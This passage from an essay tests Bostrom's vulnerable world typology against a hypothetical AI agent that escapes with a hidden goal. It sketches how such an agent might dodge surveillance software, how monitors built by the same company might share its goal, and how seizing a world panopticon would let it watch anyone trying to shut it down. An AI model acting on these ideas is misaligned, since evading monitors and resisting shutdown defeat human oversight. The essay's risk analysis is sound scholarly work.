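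These arguments show that a disaster doesn't require AI agency, but agency could still make a difference where it is present. Investigators record arson even though many fires start without an arsonist, because an arsonist may strike again. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* uses Carlsmith's framework to examine what agency contributes. Its scenarios range from one where existential catastrophe is the default outcome to one where advanced AI systems are more like tools. If agency could matter that much, it seems worth recording.

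The polycrisis exposes another weakness in the typology. Hackers, propagandists and employers do different things for different reasons, and much of the harm comes from how their actions combine. Type-2b is the nearest fit because many actors contribute, but it covers actors who each do slight damage, and someone who releases a biological weapon does more than that. A fifth type for AIs with their own goals wouldn't help, since Bales assumes that the AIs aren't trying to take over, and mixed causes would be hard to classify even if no AI ever became an actor.

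### Whether leaving the default condition would help

It would be odd to call the running case a vulnerability in Bostrom's sense if leaving the semi-anarchic default condition would make no difference to it. The hypothesis only describes what happens if civilization stays in that condition, and Bostrom allows for exceptions when he says that strong policing and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. But the concept would lose much of its purpose if the exceptions were common.

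Before the launch, leaving the default condition could plausibly help, because the global governance Bostrom has in mind could regulate development races and the deployment of potential black-ball technologies. A company that needs a huge data centre to train its agent is much easier to watch than a student making a weapon from a battery and some glass.

The outlook is worse after the launch. Bostrom's most detailed example of preventive policing is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer. People couldn't do the classifying themselves. Eight billion people awake for 16 hours a day would produce 128 billion hours of footage, and watching all of it in eight-hour shifts would take 16 billion officers.

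Bostrom's panopticon, which is supposed to protect civilization, depends on AI. If the same company trained the surveillance software and the escaped agent, they might have the same hidden goal, and the software could ignore people who were helping the agent. The panopticon could also miss the agent itself. Bostrom says that the authorities wouldn't need to break encryption because they could see everything that users type and everything on their screens, but an agent on a rented server doesn't need a keyboard or a screen.

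These problems may be solvable. The software could be a simple program that recognizes suspicious objects and has no goals, and a state could monitor data centres as closely as it monitors people. That might be enough against an agent of modest ability, but a much more capable one could probably learn what the program looks for and avoid it.

Stronger institutions would also give an escaped agent more to capture. Bostrom warns that a world government would create a single point of failure, and he accepts in a note that his remedies could in theory make civilization more vulnerable overall. He is thinking of pernicious ideologies and special interest groups, but the warning also applies to AI, because an agent that gained control of the panopticon could watch everyone who might try to switch the agent off.

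The running case is therefore a vulnerability in Bostrom's sense if civilization could have left the default condition before the launch and prevented it. Bostrom notes that a danger could become clear only shortly before the deadline for dealing with it, or even after. In the running case it probably became clear after the deadline, because the company's tests didn't reveal the agent's goal. If a coordinated world would have launched the agent anyway, leaving the default condition wouldn't have prevented the disaster. The case would then be closer to Type-0, whose definition doesn't mention that condition.

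### An invention or a rival civilization

A black ball destroys the civilization that invents it, whereas the European ships and weapons that Bostrom mentions destroyed civilizations that hadn't invented them. In the running case, the AI starts out as an invention, like the ships, but ends up using technology against a civilization, as the Europeans did.

The comparison fits in several respects. Nielsen observes that colonial powers often destroyed or oppressed indigenous populations out of indifference rather than malice, because those people were inconvenient. The agent in the running case causes deaths for much the same reason. It might also use weapons it designed itself, in which case the fatal invention would come from outside human civilization, although the agent itself came from within it. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay collecting historical analogies for superintelligence,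 also begins with takeovers by an agent with a decisive advantage.

If a misaligned AI is like a rival civilization, the four types fit it badly. They describe how a technology changes what the members of a civilization can do to themselves, or have reason to do. None of them covers conquest by a more capable party, which is what people in Tasmania faced when European ships arrived. A fifth type for such conquest would then add a cause that Bostrom's scheme leaves out.

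However, people would have built the AI and could have decided not to, whereas the Tasmanians didn't build the ships. Bostrom separates technological vulnerabilities from natural ones, such as a barrage of meteors, which arise independently of human progress. An invasion from another planet would presumably count as natural in that sense, but an AI takeover wouldn't.

Ćirković discusses a fictional case that falls between the two, from Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and she comes to despise humanity. Later, at a secret military base, she receives a message in which an alien civilization urges humans to stay silent. She replies and invites the aliens to invade.

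Ćirković uses Ye as a model of how someone joins the apocalyptic residual. The disaster is Type-1 if it is classified by her decision, provided enough other people have similar motives and access to a transmitter. This classification explains why the aliens come, but not what they want or whether they would accept a truce. A separate record would include both the person who invited them and the civilization that invaded. The running case has the same two parts, except that the company doesn't know it is inviting anyone.
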